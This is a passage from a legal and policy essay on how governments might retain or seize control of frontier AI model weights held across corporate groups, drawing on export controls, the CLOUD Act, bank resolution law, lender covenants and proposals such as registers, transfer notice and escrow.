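The government's case is much stronger when the developer sends the weights themselves abroad. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls. If the operating company sends the whole file to Dublin, nobody needs to decide whether a model's answer reveals technology, and the critics of Lutnick's letter mostly accept this.

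The developer can still act before the government does, because BIS no longer has a standing licence requirement for weights. The operating company could send a model to Dublin within an hour, and the transfer would normally be lawful if it finished before a BIS letter requiring a licence arrived. An executive could go to prison over an unlicensed transfer made after that.

The regulations do not cover published technology. If the Irish company posted the weights online for anyone to download, export law would no longer apply to them, provided the download terms left people free enough to redistribute them. The practical reason, given in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), is that nobody can contain a file after it is released worldwide. A developer could therefore escape the control by giving its model away, but it would lose its trade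 secrets and most of its revenue. It is unsettled whether a company could lawfully do this after receiving a letter.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Fable 5 might itself qualify for the exclusion because so many people used it. This argument seems weak because none of those users received the model.

### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

Export controls can stop a file from leaving, but they cannot bring one back. For that, a government needs an order to produce it.

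In December 2013 a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. The emails were stored in a Dublin data centre run by a wholly owned Microsoft subsidiary. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, arguing that an American warrant could not authorise a search in Ireland. Prosecutors answered that Microsoft's American staff could retrieve the emails from the United States.

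A district judge sided with the prosecutors in 2014. The Second Circuit reversed in 2016, holding that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not apply abroad and that the invasion of the customer's privacy would take place in Dublin. The parties argued about territory and said little about the Irish subsidiary's separate legal status.

The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress settled the issue before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act, signed on 23 March, requires communications and cloud providers to produce customers' data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

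The important word is "control", which Congress did not define. American judges have long used the term in ordinary litigation, where it covers documents that a company has a legal right to obtain and, in some courts, those it can obtain in practice. A parent that owns all of a subsidiary will usually meet either test, but a sister company may not meet either. An order to the Delaware parent would therefore probably cover the Dublin file. Whether an order to the operating company would also cover it might depend on whether that company's engineers could log in to the backup.

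The CLOUD Act applies only to a provider's customer data, so it would not cover weights that the Irish company kept on its own machine. If the company rented storage from Amazon in Dublin, a warrant could require Amazon to hand over the file. Prosecutors would have to show probable cause that the file was evidence of a crime, and a government that only wanted a better model could not do that. Prosecutors might also receive an encrypted file, because the Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. For the developer's own files, the government would more likely rely on a subpoena or a new statute using the same control test.

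### European clouds that run American software

The June shutdown worried other governments. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned about an America that "from one day to the next can turn off the switch", according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. Some European companies had already been building cloud services meant to keep data beyond the reach of American orders.

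The French companies Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in its own French data centres. S3NS, controlled by the defence group Thales, does the same with Google's software. Microsoft owns no part of Bleu, and if Microsoft's employees cannot log in to Bleu's systems, an American court would struggle to find that Microsoft controls the data there.

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is a weaker barrier because Amazon owns it. It has German companies, European managers and separate systems, but an American judge could order Amazon to use its authority over them. Microsoft has acknowledged the same problem in its European services. In June 2025 its French legal director told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's agreement.

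Independent ownership protects Bleu's data better than it protects Bleu's service. The service needs updates from Microsoft, and the US government could require a licence to export them. Without updates, the existing software would keep running, as a local copy of a model does when its licence ends, but security flaws would accumulate. A French company that only held data could ignore the US government for longer than one that needed updates from an American supplier.

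Microsoft tried to answer this concern in April 2025. It promised to store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. It also promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services.

Nobody has tested the pledge. Storing the code in Switzerland would add little by itself, because Microsoft would still control the repository and an American order could forbid the company to open it. The arrangement would be stronger if European partners had the code, the keys and the engineers to maintain it before any order arrived. Similarly, an Irish backup would do little to help a developer keep a model available abroad if only executives in California could unlock it.

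### Telegram's split keys and Pavel Durov's arrest

The messaging service Telegram claims to have made such orders difficult by design. It says it stores ordinary chats in data centres belonging to different legal entities around the world, splits the decryption keys into parts, and never keeps the keys with the data. A government would therefore need court orders from several jurisdictions to obtain a message.

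Splitting a key can work well mathematically. Suppose the example group's key is the number 7. The group picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line:

y = 7 + 3x

An officer in Dublin gets the point (1, 10), one in Zurich gets (2, 13) and one in Singapore gets (3, 16). Any two officers can redraw the line and find the key where x is 0. One officer alone learns nothing about the key, because a line through a single point could cross the y-axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with very large numbers and a different kind of arithmetic.

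French police arrested Pavel Durov, Telegram's founder and chief executive, when his plane landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Four days later, investigating judges charged him over crimes committed on the platform and over Telegram's alleged refusal to give information to the authorities. He denied wrongdoing. The judges released him on bail of €5 million and barred him from leaving France, a restriction they did not fully lift until November 2025.

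In September 2024 Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. By its own count, it met 10 French requests for user data in the first half of 2024 and 883 in the second. Durov said Telegram had already been disclosing such data in criminal cases, and that French officials had begun sending more requests through the correct channel. The timing still suggests that the arrest contributed to Telegram's increased cooperation.

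The arrest put pressure on the man who could change Telegram's policy everywhere. It does not show that the split keys failed. Telegram disclosed phone numbers and addresses, not the contents of chats, and no public evidence shows that France obtained the keys.

The example group would have the same weakness. Somebody must be able to ask two of the three officers to combine their parts, or the backup is useless to the group. If that person works in California, a single American order may be enough to get the parts combined. If the officers may refuse any instruction given under pressure, the backup is better protected, but the group may be unable to use it.

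### People, laws and copies beyond a state's reach

The oil trader Marc Rich tested how far an American court could pursue documents and people abroad. In 1982 a New York grand jury conducting a tax investigation demanded records from his Swiss company. The company refused, and a judge fined it $50,000 a day for contempt. In 1983 the company sold its American subsidiary, the main asset within the court's reach, to a firm that associates had set up, but the judge treated the sale as an attempt to avoid the fine.

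The company then agreed to produce its records, but the Swiss government seized them to stop it. The judge kept the fines running anyway, and they came to about $21 million before the company pleaded guilty and settled in 1984. Rich stayed in Switzerland, which would not extradite him, until President Clinton pardoned him in 2001. The court could punish the company because the company wanted to keep trading in the United States, but it had no similar hold on Rich, who was willing never to return.

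An engineer or key-holder with no family, property or career in the United States would be in Rich's position. China had more success with the founders of Manus, who came to Beijing when officials summoned them.

Foreign law can also give a key-holder a stronger reason to refuse a government order than loyalty to the company. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data in the EU where that access would conflict with European or national law. This could cover model weights on a rented server in Dublin. China's technology export rules could similarly stop a Chinese affiliate from sending a model abroad. American courts do not treat such laws as decisive. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that an American court could order disclosure despite a French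 law against it, though judges should consider the foreign country's interests. The Delaware parent could therefore be punished in one country for obeying the law of another.

A copy that has already left the United States is the hardest problem. American re-export rules can still apply to it, and if an Irish company ignored them, BIS could cut off its access to American chips and software. That threat is serious for a company that needs new hardware, but much less so for someone who already has a copy, the key and one eight-chip server, because BIS cannot delete the file.

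## Rules that keep control workable before a crisis

Bank regulators faced hollow control on a large scale in 2008. When international banks began to fail, most governments had neither the legal powers nor the working relationships with foreign officials to take over one part of a bank and keep it running, so they bailed out entire banks. In Britain, this took £137 billion of public money, not counting guarantees of more than £1 trillion (Cull, 2026, *Being ready for cross-border resolution*). Countries then wrote rules for resolution, in which an authority takes charge of a failing bank and keeps its essential services going while selling or winding up the business. These rules are a useful model for AI because banks do much of the preparation before anyone knows which of them will fail.

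### How banks prepare for a takeover

The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021) sets out what larger British banks should have ready:

- A map of the services they cannot do without, showing who supplies each one, from which country, under what contract, and who owns the equipment. Banks should update it at least once a year.
- Contracts that stay in force when the bank or an affiliate gets into trouble, as long as someone keeps paying.
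- Clauses that let a business go on using a service for a reasonable time after the group has sold it.
- Prices that anyone can work out in advance and that unrelated companies might have agreed.

With these records, a bank can quickly draw up a transitional service agreement, a temporary contract under which two parts of a group keep serving each other after they separate. The Bank of England plans to test whether banks can produce one, according to *Letter from Ruth Smith on firms' preparations for the third RAF assessment*.

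The *Banking Act 2009* fills gaps that contracts leave. When the Bank of England transfers a bank's shares to a new owner, the bank's former group companies must provide the services the bank needs to operate effectively. The bank can enforce this duty as if it were a contract. Existing agreements continue on their old terms until they expire. Without one, the supplier can ask for reasonable payment. The duty continues even if the supplier becomes insolvent. Section 67 (reproduced by Better Regulation) also lets the authorities cancel or rewrite the bank's contracts and impose new ones on its former affiliates, though they must aim for terms that unrelated companies would accept.

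The Act's definition of a group includes sister companies, so a similar law for AI developers would cover the example group's Irish company even if the government took only the operating company.

Article 65 of the EU's bank recovery directive, *Directive 2014/59/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), requires similar powers, including across borders. Each member state must be able to make a group company on its territory obey a supply order from another member state's authority. If France took over a bank, for example, Ireland could make the bank's Irish affiliate keep the bank's computers running.

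The duty does not cover money. When Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, its British subsidiary collapsed because it relied on daily cash from its American parent, according to CESR, a committee of European securities regulators. A government that took over an AI developer would need a budget for the developer's electricity and chips from the first day.

### Silicon Valley Bank UK

Silicon Valley Bank UK (SVB UK) served technology and life-science companies. It was a branch of an American bank until July 2022, when British regulators had it become a separate subsidiary with its own capital. Eight months later it failed, as Cull and the Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) describe:

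1. On Friday 10 March 2023, a run on the American parent spread to Britain. Customers withdrew £2.9 billion from SVB UK, about 30 per cent of its deposits, and the bank met every request.
2. At about 5pm London time, American officials announced that they had closed the parent. SVB UK's assets still exceeded its debts by £1.4 billion, but it could not survive alone because it used the parent's technology, including its payment systems.
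3. At 11pm the Bank of England said it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency. Deposit insurance would have covered only £306 million of the remaining £6.7 billion.
4. Over the weekend several possible buyers came forward. HSBC was the only credible one, and the only one that did not ask for public support.
5. At 7am on Monday the Bank of England wrote off £355 million of SVB UK's capital instruments and transferred all its shares to HSBC for £1.

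HSBC now owned a bank that ran on its former American parent's computers. HSF Kramer's *SVB UK resolution* (2023) lists a power to secure continuity of services among those the Bank of England may have used. But a British official could hardly have enforced that power against an American bank controlled by the US government. Contracts with the American parent fell outside the British regime, according to Mondaq's *Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited*. The Bank of England worked with American officials to arrange access to the systems.

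The regulators had made SVB UK a separate company with its own capital but not its own technology. The Bank of England could therefore sell it, but the buyer depended on American goodwill for the technology. A rule that only required the example group's American business to be a separate company would have the same defect.

If the US government took over the operating company during a political dispute, it could not count on similar goodwill from Ireland. Britain has a procedure for recognising foreign bank resolutions, but Cull explains that the foreign action must produce an outcome broadly comparable to that of a British resolution, and that Britain can refuse on grounds such as human rights or harm to its financial stability. If Ireland modelled a law on this procedure, it might recognise a takeover meant to contain a dangerous model but refuse to recognise one meant to remove a model's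 safeguards.

Banking law also allows a temporary public owner. If the Bank of England cannot find a buyer for a failing bank's business, it can move the business into a bridge bank that it controls, normally for up to two years, and can remove the old managers (Bank of England's *Operational guide to transfer resolution* (2026)). When the Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009, the leftover company kept supplying services until the new owner had permanent arrangements. A bank can run conservatively for two years and remain useful, but a temporary owner of an AI developer would have to keep paying for research, because a model left unchanged for that long would be far behind its rivals.

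### Reaching suppliers outside the group

Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, and a duty that binds only affiliates would not cover those providers. An EU rule for clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of financial trades, covers more than affiliates. According to the text on Better Regulation, the authorities can order a failing clearing house's members, as well as its affiliates, to provide services that a buyer needs. An AI law could similarly extend the duty to the developer's main cloud provider.

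A government can also get some of this by contract. The UK government's *Resolution planning guidance note* (2021) says that new contracts for critical services, and other outsourcing contracts worth over £10 million a year, should require the supplier to provide resolution-planning information and an insolvency continuity plan. The Pentagon could ask for the same before buying access to a model, though a developer that didn't want government work could refuse.

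### J.Crew and the clauses lenders wrote afterwards

Lenders have a similar worry, because a borrower may move the assets that secure a loan. J.Crew had borrowed about $1.5 billion, partly against its brand. Its loan agreement limited how much the company could transfer to subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the debt, but in December 2016 it found a way through:

1. It used two allowances in the agreement, of $150 million and $100 million, to transfer 72 per cent of its American trademark rights to a subsidiary outside the guarantee.
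2. Another clause let that subsidiary pass on whatever it had received. The rights went to a Cayman company that the agreement classed as unrestricted, meaning that its limits did not apply there.

J.Crew's stores then paid royalties to use their own name, and in 2017 the company used the brand to back new debt. Most of the lenders settled, but a minority sued. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in 2020, and both the original lenders and the holders of the brand-backed debt exchanged their claims for shares.

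Lenders responded with "J.Crew blockers", clauses that stop unrestricted subsidiaries from owning important intellectual property. Better versions also forbid exclusive licences to those subsidiaries, since an exclusive licence can transfer most of a brand's value without transferring title. Some blockers are weaker because they let the borrower decide what counts as important. A blocker that covers only intellectual property can also be too narrow. It would not have stopped the healthcare company Envision from putting most of its surgery-centre business into unrestricted subsidiaries in 2022.

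An AI law based on these clauses would allow only companies under its continuity duties to own or exclusively license a frontier model. It would have to cover chains of transfers, or the example group could send a model to Dublin through a company the drafters had overlooked. Lenders who took model weights as security might write such a clause themselves, but they would do it to get their money back, and J.Crew's lenders show that a majority will waive its objections if paid enough.

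### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The US government's share in U.S. Steel carries no right to profits. It gives the government one seat on the board and a veto over certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, moving the company's legal home, production or jobs out of the country, and cutting promised investment. It also restricts plant closures. While Donald Trump is president, he or his nominee exercises these vetoes, and the Treasury and Commerce departments take over afterwards.

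The share has already changed a decision at U.S. Steel. In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the workers. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that Trump would use his veto.

A similar share in the example group's Delaware parent could stop it from redomiciling or assigning new models to the Irish company. The veto would work well against decisions that need a board meeting and a signature, such as closing a steel mill, but badly against an engineer who can copy weights to Dublin in half an hour. The Granite City case also shows how easily a power justified by national security can extend to decisions about local jobs.

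### Foreign-owned defence contractors

When a foreign company owns an American contractor that does classified work, the Pentagon requires measures to keep the parent from using its votes to obtain secrets or interfere with the work. The measures depend on how much control the parent has. Under a special security agreement, the parent keeps some seats on the contractor's board, but independent American directors with security clearances must outnumber its representatives. The British company BAE Systems runs much of its American business this way. Under a proxy agreement, cleared Americans exercise the parent's votes, and the parent keeps a say only in major decisions such as a merger or the sale of the business.

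The contractor may also have to list the services it shares with its foreign affiliates and get them approved. This could expose a dependence like SVB UK's before it caused trouble. In the example group, officials would see that the operating company's right to run its models depended on a licence from its Dublin affiliate, and could require a change before awarding a contract.

These rules mainly address foreign owners, but the example group's parent is American. Still, the disclosure form covers contracts with foreigners, so it should reveal the Irish licence. The bigger weakness is that the penalty, losing the security clearance, doesn't deter a company with no classified contracts. Independent directors also owe their duties to the company and may resist a takeover as firmly as the parent's own directors would.

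### A register of weights, code and compute

The bank regulator's map suggests a register of a developer's main assets. For the example group, it might begin like this:

| Asset | Legal owner | Location | Who can use it | What a takeover could end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working copies of the weights | Irish company | US servers | Operating company's engineers | The licence |
| Backup of the weights | Irish company | Dublin, encrypted | Whoever has the key | Nothing |
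| Training code | Irish company | US servers | Operating company's engineers | The licence |
| Data centres | Operating company | United States | Operating company's engineers | Any power or loan contract with a change-of-control clause |

A government could use the register to find out which companies and people to name in an order. The register would matter most to a government that wanted to stop a model and had to find every copy.

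The register should not take much staff time, because a developer already needs most of this information to protect its weights, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. The register would also be very useful to a thief. Regulators could reduce that risk by having the developer keep the exact locations and the names of key-holders under seal until a court or inspector needed them.

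Updating the register once a year would suit a bank's payment system but would be too infrequent for a developer that makes new copies every day. The developer could instead report within a day whenever a copy went to a new company, country or cloud provider. Inspectors would still miss a copy that someone had deliberately hidden, unless they could compare the register with the access logs.

### Notice and consent before transfers

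Under a transfer rule, a developer would have to notify a regulator before assigning a frontier model to another company, sending a usable copy abroad or giving a foreign affiliate the key to the model. The regulator might have 30 days to object. Routine copying between approved American servers would not require notice. The advance notice that Anthropic once had to give its trust was a private version of this rule.

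Britain has tried a broader version. Its National Security and Investment Act lets ministers examine purchases of assets, including intellectual property, and in 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. The Act can apply to reorganisations within a corporate group, even when the ultimate owner stays the same. Companies complained about the paperwork, and in July 2025 the government said it would exempt some of these reorganisations from compulsory notification. An AI rule covering every internal transfer would probably provoke the same complaints, but exempting them all would leave out the move to Dublin.

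A notice rule gives officials time only if the developer obeys it. But a data centre can slow down a developer that does not. If it limited outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, a two-terabyte model would take:

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun restricting outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights, to prevent theft. A limit like this would also slow an unauthorised transfer by the developer's own executives, if they could not switch it off without leaving a record. But it would slow legitimate work between sites, and it would not stop someone from leaving with the weights on a portable drive.

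### Licences that survive a takeover

A law could prevent change-of-control clauses from ending a developer's right to run its models because a government has lawfully intervened. American bankruptcy law has a precedent. In *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985), a bankrupt technology owner cancelled a licence, and its licensee lost the right to use the technology. Congress changed the law in 1988 so that licensees of patents, copyrights and trade secrets could keep using them if they went on paying royalties.

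If the example group's contracts continued, the government-run operating company would keep paying the Irish company a net $4 billion a year, and the Irish company would own every new model the operating company's engineers produced. A good law would therefore need something like section 67, allowing an official to keep the licence in force, end the research contract and set a fair royalty. It should also cover termination for other reasons, since the Irish company could otherwise wait for a late payment and use it to end the licence.

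Investors would lose some of their protection against a bad new owner, and a developer would have to explain to foreign partners why their termination rights might not work. The law could fail outright in an Irish court, although the US government could still order the Delaware parent to make the Irish company comply. If the operating company had only hosted access to the model, a legal victory months after the Irish company cut off that access would be of little use.

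### A working copy in escrow

In software escrow, a supplier leaves its source code with an independent custodian, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. A frontier developer could deposit its model's weights, the code that runs them, and instructions for the hardware. The custodian would keep the encrypted deposit, and a court would hold the key. Engineers would need to test each deposit by loading the model and comparing its answers with the original's, because an untested backup may not work.

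The closest American proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would let the Energy Department request a frontier model's weights, code and training data for a testing programme. A developer that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. It would also require the department to suggest ways of dealing with superintelligence, including possible nationalisation. If the testing agency kept the files, it would in effect have an escrow copy that it could open without a court's approval.

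Escrow would preserve a government's access to a model if the model were deleted, its keys were lost or its hosted service shut down. The developer would have to update the deposit monthly rather than yearly to keep it useful. The government would still need engineers and chips to use the model.

The obvious drawback is that an extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, recommends keeping weights on a small number of closely monitored systems. If each storage site had an independent 1 per cent chance of theft each year, adding a fourth site to three would raise the total risk from about 3 per cent to nearly 4. The developer could avoid a new site by protecting one of its existing American copies from deletion, but then its own staff would be guarding a copy that the government wanted to keep out of the staff's hands.

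Escrow is a poor idea for a government that wants to stop a dangerous model, because it adds another copy to secure. The register and the transfer rule would help much more.

### The case against making takeovers easier

Each of these rules would also help a government that wanted a model for bad reasons. Escrow, for example, would make it easier for an official to use Claude for mass surveillance. Today the official would probably need the developer's engineers, who might refuse, or a lawsuit, which would give a judge time to intervene. A structure that makes a takeover harder can therefore protect the public as well as the shareholders. It also encourages governments to negotiate, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic before it turned to threats.

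That protection is accidental, however. Executives who can refuse to help with surveillance can also refuse to stop a dangerous service, and the public did not elect them. Writing limits into the law makes more sense than hoping a badly designed takeover will fail when it should. In bank resolution, for example, the bank must be failing or likely to fail, the action must serve the public interest, and an independent valuer checks whether creditors would have done better in an insolvency. An AI law could require a defined trigger, a judge's approval before anyone opened the escrow copy, and a separate decision by Congress before the government removed a model's safeguards. These limits would be weaker in practice than on paper, because judges often defer to officials who say that lives are at risk.

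Investors have good reason to worry about what they would be paid if a government took over an AI developer. SVB UK's shareholder gave up a business with a book value of £1.4 billion for £1. The Bank of England could defend that price because SVB UK could not have survived its parent's failure. A government could not use that defence if it took over an AI developer at the height of its success, so a law that promised less than market value would make it harder for developers to raise the billions they spend on chips. Even full compensation might not satisfy investors who expected the next model to be worth far more than the last.

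Developers could also move assets abroad before the law took effect. They would struggle to move their data centres, but the months between a bill's announcement and its passage are plenty of time to assign patents and send a copy of the weights abroad. Congress could apply the transfer rule to anything that happened after the bill's introduction, but that would not bring back weights that had already been sent. New companies are harder to keep within the law's reach, because founders who dislike it can put their intellectual property in another country from the start. A rule that applies only above a high spending threshold would not cover these companies at first, and by the time they crossed it, their intellectual property would already be abroad.
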